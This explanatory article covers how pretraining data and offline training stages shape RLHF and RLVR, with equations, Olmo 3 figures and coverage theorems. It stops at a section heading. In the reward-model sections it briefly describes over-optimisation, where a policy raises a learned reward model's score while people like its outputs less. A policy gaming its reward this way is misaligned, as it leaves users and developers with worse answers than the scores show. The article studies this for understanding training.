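# How pretraining data and offline training shape reinforcement learning from human feedback

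## The stages of training, and which of them are offline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their choices. In each round of training, the language model then generates new answers, the second model scores them, and an update shifts probability towards the answers with high scores.

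Before RLHF starts, a model has usually trained on trillions of tokens of fixed text and, in recent recipes, a million or more example answers. Researchers disagree about how far those earlier stages determine the result. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) summarizes one view as "Base models determine the ceiling," meaning that later training only helps a model reach what it could already do. Lambert leaves open whether the much longer reinforcement learning runs of the last two years still fit this view or teach new abilities.

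Few developers publish the data behind every stage. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, which makes it a convenient worked example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these amounts for the reasoning version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model):

| Stage | Data | Amount | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
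| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion tokens | Existing documents |
| Midtraining | The best pretraining text, plus maths, code, question answering and instructions | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, then merged | Documents and task data |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, plus midtraining data | 100 billion tokens | Documents and task data |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with worked reasoning and answers | 2.25 million examples | Mostly two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
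| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one better and one worse | 200,000 pairs | Two other models, one strong and one weak |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts only | About 105,000 prompts | The model itself, during training |

The first phase of pretraining took about 40,700 GPU-days. A later extension of the reinforcement learning run, which produced version 3.1 of the model, took another 4,700.

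### Pretraining and midtraining

Pretraining minimises the next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ of a document with $T$ tokens, $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or kind. With the loss fixed, data quality can affect training only through which documents are included and how many times each one appears.

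Lambert says that typical pretraining sets contain 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much data as they use. For Olmo 3, preparing the data included removing duplicates across the whole collection and repeating higher-quality documents.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, the prompt is "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida in the same year. A model with later training names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

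After pretraining, many developers now add a shorter phase called midtraining, which keeps the next-token loss but changes the text. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. It still has no agreed definition. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts long-context extension as midtraining, while the Olmo 3 recipe lists it separately. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) gives a workable definition of midtraining as a phase smaller than pretraining and larger than what follows, in which specialised text such as code or maths is added while some general text stays in the mix. If no general text remains, the paper calls the phase continued pretraining. *ReMiT* (2026) adds that developers usually cut the learning rate, which controls the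 size of each parameter update, quickly during midtraining.

Liu and colleagues also tested how midtraining affects later fine-tuning. They pretrained small models, of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text, mixed in one of five kinds of specialised data partway through, and then fine-tuned each model on one of four tasks. With 20% code in the mix, the largest model's loss after fine-tuning on Python fell from 2.174 to 1.888. Maths, instructions, general knowledge and better web text all left it at about 2.17. The maths mix lowered the loss on school maths problems from 0.942 to 0.851. So the benefit depended on a match between the midtraining text and the later task, at least at this scale. The experiments ended with supervised fine-tuning, so they did not test whether the advantage lasts through reinforcement learning.

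Midtraining also makes the term "base model" less precise. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in their midtraining data to prepare the model for later stages. An experiment that applies reinforcement learning "directly to the base model" may therefore start from a model that has already been trained on many assistant-style answers.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training, the name for everything after the base model, normally opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates a fixed set of example answers. The loss is almost the same as before:

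$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y^\star|} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y^\star$ is the example answer to it, and $|y^\star|$ is the length of that answer in tokens. The one real change is that the sum runs over the answer only, so the model gets no credit for predicting the prompt. By Lambert's rough count, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the modern recipe standard, used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. The result is a model that replies in the expected format.

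*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI study of summaries of Reddit posts, points out two weaknesses of imitation. The likelihood loss treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error. It also pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. Comparisons between answers can supply the judgement of quality that imitation lacks.

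### The reward model

A reward model turns comparisons into a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the two like this:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$; $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\succ$ means "preferred to". Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices that labellers in fact made:

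$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. Only differences between answers to the same prompt count. One could add ten points to every answer to a given prompt and the loss would not move.

A reward model has to understand the text that it scores, so training usually starts from an existing language model. Stiennon and colleagues took their supervised model, added a new layer that outputs a single number, and trained the whole model on comparisons, of which they released 64,832. They also tested reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the size of the model raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8%, more than the roughly 1.1% gained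 by doubling the number of comparisons.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward

In the last stage the language model becomes a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. The action here is an answer. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

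In this formula $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the current policy generates the answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. In practice the trainer samples a prompt, generates an answer with the policy, computes the score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio for that answer, and updates the parameters with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each step.

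The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies with penalties of different strengths and asking labellers to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the reward model's predicted scores kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the model's ranking was negatively correlated with theirs. This is usually called over-optimisation.

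The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write for a general reward $r$ as

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, that the better one leads by one point, and that $\beta = 0.5$. If the reference policy gives the better answer probability 0.1, the optimum gives it 0.45. If the reference policy gives it 0.001, the optimum gives it 0.007. The same feedback does far less for an answer that the earlier stages made rare, which is why theorists pay so much attention to coverage, the probability that a model already gives to good answers.

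The pretrained model therefore enters RLHF at three points. It provides the policy's starting parameters, which determine the answers the policy samples at first. It also provides the reference policy, and training penalises the policy for departing from that distribution. Finally, it provides the body of the reward model, where what it learned from text affects how the reward model generalises from a limited number of comparisons to answers no labeller has seen. A change in pretraining data can act through any of these, and an experiment that replaces the base model everywhere changes all three at once.

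### Preference training without sampling

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that the reward stands alone:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible answers, but it depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between answers to one prompt, the term cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^\star$ gives the DPO loss:

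$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The quantity $s_\theta(x,y)$ replaces the reward model's score. It is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. The other symbols keep their meanings, and $\mathcal{D}$ is again a stored set of comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. The reference policy should match the model that produced the stored answers. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a substitute on the preferred answers.

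Olmo 3 shows how much the contrast between the two answers in a preference pair can matter. Ettinger and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint that averaged 70.3 across ten benchmarks. Training it further to imitate answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. Training the checkpoint instead with DPO, on the same kind of answers each paired with a worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, raised the average to 72.9. No person labelled these pairs; the larger model's answer was treated as the preferred one.

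They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on each model, with automatic checks as the reward. The SFT model rose from 70.1 to 71.9, and the model further trained with DPO rose from 72.7 to 74.1. The DPO model kept most of its lead from training on the stored pairs (2.2 of 2.6 points), though each figure comes from a single run.

### Two meanings of "offline"

People who study training data tend to call every stage before reinforcement learning offline, because pretraining, midtraining and SFT all use text fixed in advance. People who study preference methods use the word more narrowly, to distinguish two ways of learning from preferences, often starting from the same SFT model. Offline methods such as DPO train on stored pairs, while "online" or "on-policy" methods train on answers that the current model generates during training. The following sections cover offline training in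 both senses.

The offline stages all use fixed data, which doesn't change in response to what the model does. If a policy picks up a bad habit halfway through training, a stored dataset corrects it only if the data happens to contain examples of that habit. In online training, the habit appears in the model's samples and gets a score, which may discourage or reinforce it.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) treats online reinforcement learning, offline reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback as separate settings, each with its own theory. The standard RLHF pipeline spans more than one of these settings, because its reward model can learn from a stored dataset while its policy learns from fresh samples. These samples are not always entirely fresh. To save time, the Olmo 3 system generates answers on separate machines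 and replaces their copy of the model mid-answer, so one answer can contain tokens from slightly different versions of the policy.

### The first experiments on the choice

The earliest work on RLHF for language models compared offline and online collection of labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. In the offline condition, people labelled only text from the original model. In the online condition, people kept labelling text from the changing policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. The policy sampled fresh text in both conditions, so "offline" here describes only the labelling. With 5,000 labels on the style tasks, the two conditions performed about equally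 well. With 60,000 labels on summaries, judges preferred the online version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles according to the paper's results table, although its introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Even so, the researchers advised against fully online collection because it complicated the software, made faults hard to isolate, and let poor labelling go unnoticed until a run was over. They proposed collecting labels in large batches instead, as Stiennon and colleagues did a year later. The later team described this as moving "entirely to the offline setting", but their batches included samples from current policies. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and people preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They had also changed the models and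 the supervision of labellers, so the improvement cannot be credited to batching alone.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that an offline stage changed which strategy reinforcement learning settled on. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. When they fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries before reinforcement learning, the figures were 6% and 30%. Labellers preferred the policy trained without the offline stage. It was also more accurate, with 26 of 30 Reddit summaries free of unsupported statements, compared with 11 of 30 for the policy that had been fine-tuned first.

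### Rewards that a program can check

Much of the newest evidence comes from a relative of RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The loop is the same, with a pretrained model generating answers and an algorithm reinforcing those that score well, but the score comes from an automatic check. In Olmo 3, a maths answer earns 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, and a program earns its reward by passing tests. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

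$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j)$$

A positive $A_i$ makes answer $y_i$ more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the answers fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so here too the starting model limits what training can achieve.

However, RLVR changes two of the three places where the pretrained model enters RLHF. It uses no learned reward model, so the reward does not depend on a pretrained model, and there are no reward-model scores to drift from human judgement. It also often omits the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Ettinger and colleagues dropped this penalty, calling that common practice, and saw no over-optimisation or instability as a result. Lambert accordingly names over-optimisation as the main difficulty for RLHF and generalisation across tasks as the main difficulty for RLVR. An RLVR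 experiment on pretraining data can inform RLHF research about which answers a model can produce and reinforce, but not about whether a reward model built from the same data would rank those answers as people do.

Actual recipes mix the two. Lambert notes that much of the feedback in current RLHF comes from AI systems rather than humans. No program can check the answers to Olmo 3's chat prompts, so another language model, Qwen3 32B, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.

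## Mathematical results on what reinforcement learning needs from the pretrained model

The exact solution of the RLHF objective, which reweights the reference policy, assumes that the reward of every possible answer is known. In real training, rewards are known only for answers that have been produced, so much of the theory is about how hard it is to find good answers.

### Deriving the exact solution

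For a single prompt, the objective is an average over the policy's answers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Because $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms in the denominator do not sum to one. Dividing each of them by their sum, $Z$, produces a proper probability distribution $\pi^\star$, and the objective becomes

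$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star), \qquad \pi^\star(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^\star$.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets RL with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A Bayesian update can't raise a prior of zero, so if the pretrained model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can make that answer possible.

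Small probabilities matter almost as much. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and $\beta$ is 0.5. The table compares two pretrained models that differ only in how often they give answer C.

| Answer | Reward | First model, before | First model, after | Second model, before | Second model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.891 | 0.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.099 | 0.43 | 0.099 | 0.34 |
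| C | 2 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Before tuning, the two models have nearly the same average reward, 0.10 and 0.12. After tuning, the averages are 0.50 and 0.84. A tenfold increase in an answer's starting probability has the same effect on its probability after tuning as adding $\beta\ln 10$ points (1.15 here) to its reward.

A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so an answer's probability is almost never exactly zero. Rare answers are still an obstacle in practice, because the trainer must sample an answer before anything can score it. On average, the first model gives answer C once in 1,000 samples, and the second gives it once in 100.

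### Coverage and the next-token loss

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to exploit rare good answers. It draws $N$ answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without any training. If a single sample is right with probability $p$, at least one of the $N$ is right with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which experimenters report as pass@k. With 100 samples, a 0.1% chance per sample gives a 9.5% chance of at least one right answer, and a 1% chance gives 63%.

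Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, asked whether next-token training tends to produce models that do well under this kind of sampling. They define the coverage profile of a trained model $\hat\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu,\; y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_D$ is the distribution of answers in the training data. The name is slightly confusing, since a high value is bad. It is the share of the data's answers that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare. They prove that best-of-N succeeds when this share is small for the answers a task needs, and fails when it is large.

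The usual measure of pretraining, the cross-entropy loss, is the average logarithm of the same ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the data. This average can mislead because errors add up over tokens. An error of 0.01 per token comes to 20 over a 2,000-token answer. Chen and colleagues derive a simple bound from the loss, which shows that about $e^{20/\varepsilon}$ samples are sufficient for such a model to reach a failure rate of $\varepsilon$. For a 10% failure rate, that is $e^{200}$ samples, which is useless as a prediction.

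Rare events cause the other problem. Suppose one answer makes up 0.1% of the data and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the answer never appears in the training set. If it doesn't, the model that best fits the training set gives it probability zero, and the model's expected loss on new data is infinite even though it misses only one answer in a thousand.

In a small graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the model's divergence from the data distribution fell throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage also predicted best-of-N success better than divergence did.

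The main theorem, the coverage principle, is that coverage improves with more training data faster than cross-entropy does. For a simple class of models with $d$ adjustable weights and $n$ training sequences, the uncovered share falls roughly as $d/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. The cross-entropy error can grow in proportion to the length of the sequences, but the coverage bound almost entirely avoids this growth. This is because each training example to which a model gives a probability $N$ times too low adds $\log N$ to its loss. A model that underestimated many examples this way would fit the data worse than the true distribution does, so it could not have the lowest loss.

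The theorem describes the model that exactly minimises the loss, which practical optimisers may not find. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can depend on sequence length after all under plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of updating a model on one batch at a time. Rescaling the gradients removes the dependence. They suspect, but have not proved, that Adam, a standard optimiser in language modelling, has a similar benefit.

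These results also assume that the model class contains the true data distribution, that prompts come from the same distribution in both stages, and that pretraining text comes divided into prompts and responses. The most important assumption for data quality is that good answers are already reasonably common in the data. In one example, 10% of the data's answers are correct, and a model that fails to cover a share $\varepsilon$ of the data has a best-of-N error of about $10\varepsilon$. If only 0.1% were correct, the error would be about $1{,}000\varepsilon$, so a model can cover its corpus very well and still miss the few documents that a later task depends on.

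### Searching for rare answers

Best-of-N always samples from the pretrained model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model it samples from and might search more cleverly. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs of that search, the number of answers that somebody must score and the number that the model must generate. Their measure of coverage is the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises the probability of any answer:

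$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In the first column of the worked example, it is about 32 because of answer C. It cannot exceed $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards, so a strong penalty also makes the target easier to reach.

An algorithm that deliberately explores can succeed with few scores even when coverage is poor, but it still needs a lot of computation. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the regime they focus on, any algorithm in their framework must generate at least about $\min(C_{\text{cov}}, e^{R/\beta})$ answers in the worst case, unless it scores a sizeable fraction of all possible answers. Their proof uses a problem with one good answer hidden among many. The algorithm can either search the model's parameters blindly or keep sampling from the pretrained model until that answer appears.

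The same paper gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It generates many answers from the reference policy but requests scores only for pairs that differ enough from those it has already scored. Better coverage reduces the computation needed, while the number of scores stays modest. Ordinary online DPO does not explore deliberately, and in the worst case the number of scores it needs also grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$.

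These results assume that the policy's internal features are fixed and that only a final linear layer is learned. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) makes a similar assumption and studies tasks where each prompt has one correct answer and the model is rewarded only if its whole answer is correct. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of training steps needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If the base model is guessing, $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer, and is one in $10^{20}$ for an answer of 20 tokens with 10 options each.

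Average performance therefore depends on the prompts that the base model handles worst. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that getting below the base model's error rate can take exponentially many reward checks, and that no other pretraining algorithm avoids this in general. They also estimated the probability of a correct answer on 500 maths problems for Qwen3-8B and its base version. Post-training had raised this probability across much of the difficulty range, but the estimates for the hardest problems were zero for both models.

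If a checker can judge each token as the model writes it, the worst-case number of checks grows with $20 \times 10$ instead of $10^{20}$, because the base model only has to find the next correct token after a correct beginning. Such a checker is hard to obtain, especially where the reward represents human preference.

### How training can lose coverage

Good coverage at the start may also disappear during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO builds on. They construct a problem with one prompt, where the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Best-of-N would find that answer after a handful of samples. REINFORCE pushes the answer's probability to almost zero while the average reward keeps rising, and then progress stalls. The algorithm needs a number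 of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. Sampling noise does not cause this, since the algorithm has the exact gradient at every step.

When each answer has its own parameter, the gradient for that parameter is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the worked example, B's parameter therefore rises about 47 times as much as C's on the first step with the first pretrained model. C is the better answer, but B is so much more common that C's probability falls relative to B's.

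A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to end up close to the best reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the best answer has become extremely rare. Huang and colleagues propose using a strong penalty and resetting the reference to the current policy after each round of training. If every round reached its exact optimum in the worked example, the probability of answer C would rise from 0.001 to 0.03, then 0.32, then 0.80. For simplified versions of PPO and related algorithms, again with fixed features, they prove that these resets keep the amount of training needed at most polynomial in the base model's coverage.

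Each reset also lets the policy move further from the original model. This is harmless if the reward is correct, as the theorem assumes, but with a learned reward model it removes some of the protection against over-optimisation.

### Stored pairs and fresh samples

The question of coverage also arises in offline preference training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with RLHF on the same stored preferences. Neither method collects new labels, and only RLHF samples new answers during training.

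They take the stored answers to come from the reference policy and consider two conditions on it. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

In effect, the reference policy must give every possible answer some minimum probability. Local coverage requires the same bound, with a constant $C_{\text{KL}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

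Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, using a counterexample with three answers. The reference policy gives the first two answers probability 0.5 each and never gives the third, and people like the first two equally. A policy with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has the same DPO loss as the reference policy, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities. But this policy gives the third answer, which never appears in the data, 10% of the time, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

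RLHF catches this because it computes the penalty on the policy's own answers. If the third answer appears, the penalty for it is enormous. Provided that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the tuned policy remains within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ of the reference, and local coverage suffices. With an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ in the learned reward, measured on the reference policy's answers, the losses relative to the best policy are

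$$\text{DPO: } O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad \text{RLHF: } O\big(C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

Since $C_{\text{KL}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$, the guarantee for RLHF is at least as good and may be far better.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The counterexample shows that a bad policy can have a low DPO loss, but not that training would find that policy. Real language models also formally satisfy global coverage, because they give every answer some probability, but the constant is extremely large. The local constant can be large too.

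Song and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabelled answers. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the reference fell from 69 to 49. So at least part of DPO's weakness in this test came from the missing penalty, not from a shortage of labels.

Collecting fresh labels during training also speeds up convergence. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compares offline DPO with a version that collects new preference pairs from the current policy in each round. Both need enough data to overcome the initial policy's poor coverage, and a worse starting model increases that amount. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, offline DPO needs that amount multiplied by a further $1/\varepsilon^2$. The on-policy version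 needs only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, because better samples improve the policy, which then produces better samples for the next round.

### Why the stages may want different data

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, ICML 2026) studies which data each training stage should use, whereas coverage theory treats the data as given. The paper uses a small regression problem in which each prompt lists some input vectors $x$ with outputs $y = w\cdot x$, and the network has to work out the hidden weights $w$. In pretraining, the network estimates $w$ in one step. In post-training, it improves its estimate over several steps, which stand in for written reasoning.

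A "skill" in this setting is a direction in the space of inputs, and pretraining data is balanced if the inputs vary enough in every direction. Suppose the variance in one direction was $s$ during pretraining and the new task adds $\delta$. With long prompts, each reasoning step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by a factor of size $\delta/s$. For $\delta=1$, the error halves at each step if $s=2$ but grows tenfold at each step if $s=0.1$. Balanced pretraining therefore gives the network the ability to refine an estimate over several steps without the error growing. Post-training "activates" this ability, which is latent in the sense that it was never tested during pretraining.

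Supervised fine-tuning gives the network the correct intermediate estimate at every step, so errors do not build up. It can correct directions that pretraining covered poorly, and Javanmard and colleagues find that the best examples for it are those that are hard for the pretrained network. But it also overwrites what the network learned in any other direction the examples involve. When the fine-tuning data overlapped slightly with directions that pretraining had covered, adding examples first reduced the error and then increased it.

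Their version of reinforcement learning scores only the final estimate. Its gradient contains the error factor raised to the power of the number of steps, so it nearly vanishes on tasks the network has mastered and explodes on tasks new to it. This kind of training works best on tasks the network partly learned in pretraining, with small updates and plenty of data. The same contrast appeared in a GPT-2-style network of 9.5 million parameters, where beyond some point more fine-tuning data made performance worse, while more data with feedback on the final estimate kept improving it.

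The paper's setting differs greatly from RLHF. Its "reinforcement learning" is regression towards the known correct answer, so the network never has to sample a good answer before learning from one. This removes the coverage problem, and there are no human preferences either. "Small" is also relative when describing fine-tuning sets, since the developers of Olmo 3 used 2.25 million examples. The more transferable idea is that fine-tuning helps most where pretraining was thin and does some harm elsewhere.

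### Imperfect rewards and new prompts

Wider coverage helps only if the reward model scores the added good answers above the added bad ones, because the exact solution reweights answers by the reward they receive, even when that reward is wrong. If the score of 2 for answer C in the worked example is a mistake by the reward model, and people would give C a 0, the pretrained model that assigns C more probability produces the worse result after tuning. Its true average reward is 0.34, compared with 0.43 for the other model.

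Song and colleagues account for reward errors only through their average size on the reference policy's answers. None of these theorems models how the pretraining data shapes the reward model's errors. The KL penalty also doesn't necessarily compensate for a faulty reward. In experiments that *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites, an explicit KL penalty increased the reward model's score at the same distance from the starting model, but not the true reward. The theorems also don't cover what happens after tuning, except for a separate result on "elasticity", which concerns how readily further training undoes the tuning.

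The other large gap in these results is generalisation between prompts. The exact solution treats each prompt separately, and the worst-case examples in Foster and colleagues and in Huang and colleagues each contain a single prompt. Where the theorems cover unseen prompts, these usually come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and learning transfers to them through fixed features, whereas a real network's features change as it trains.

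When answers share features, an update can move probability to answers that received no feedback. Song and colleagues describe three answers with the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), each starting at probability one third. Suppose labellers compare only the first two and prefer the second. An update that shifts one unit of weight from the first feature to the second changes the probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both of the compared answers become less likely, while the third answer's probability doubles. The model has generalised well if the third answer is the best, but the same labels would have produced the same update if it were the worst.

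## Experiments that pretrain models from scratch and then apply reinforcement learning

To test how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning, researchers have to change that data. Outsiders can't change a released model's pretraining data, and usually they can't see it either. If such a model starts to solve a new kind of problem during reinforcement learning, its answers would look much the same whether it learned the method from the rewards or from thousands of worked examples in pretraining.

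Three recent studies pretrained their own models and then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than human preferences. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used artificial arithmetic problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) used general text with a large share of maths. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess games.

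| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Pretraining data | Stage before reinforcement learning | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million | 10 billion tokens of generated problems with solutions | None, or midtraining | A correct final answer; in some runs, correct steps too |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1 billion and 4 billion | 50 to 60 billion tokens of web text, reference works and maths | None, or SFT | A correct final answer, with a little credit for format |
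| Shen and colleagues | 5 million to 1 billion | Up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games | SFT on generated lines of play | Every move of a puzzle's solution |

### How much exposure a skill needs

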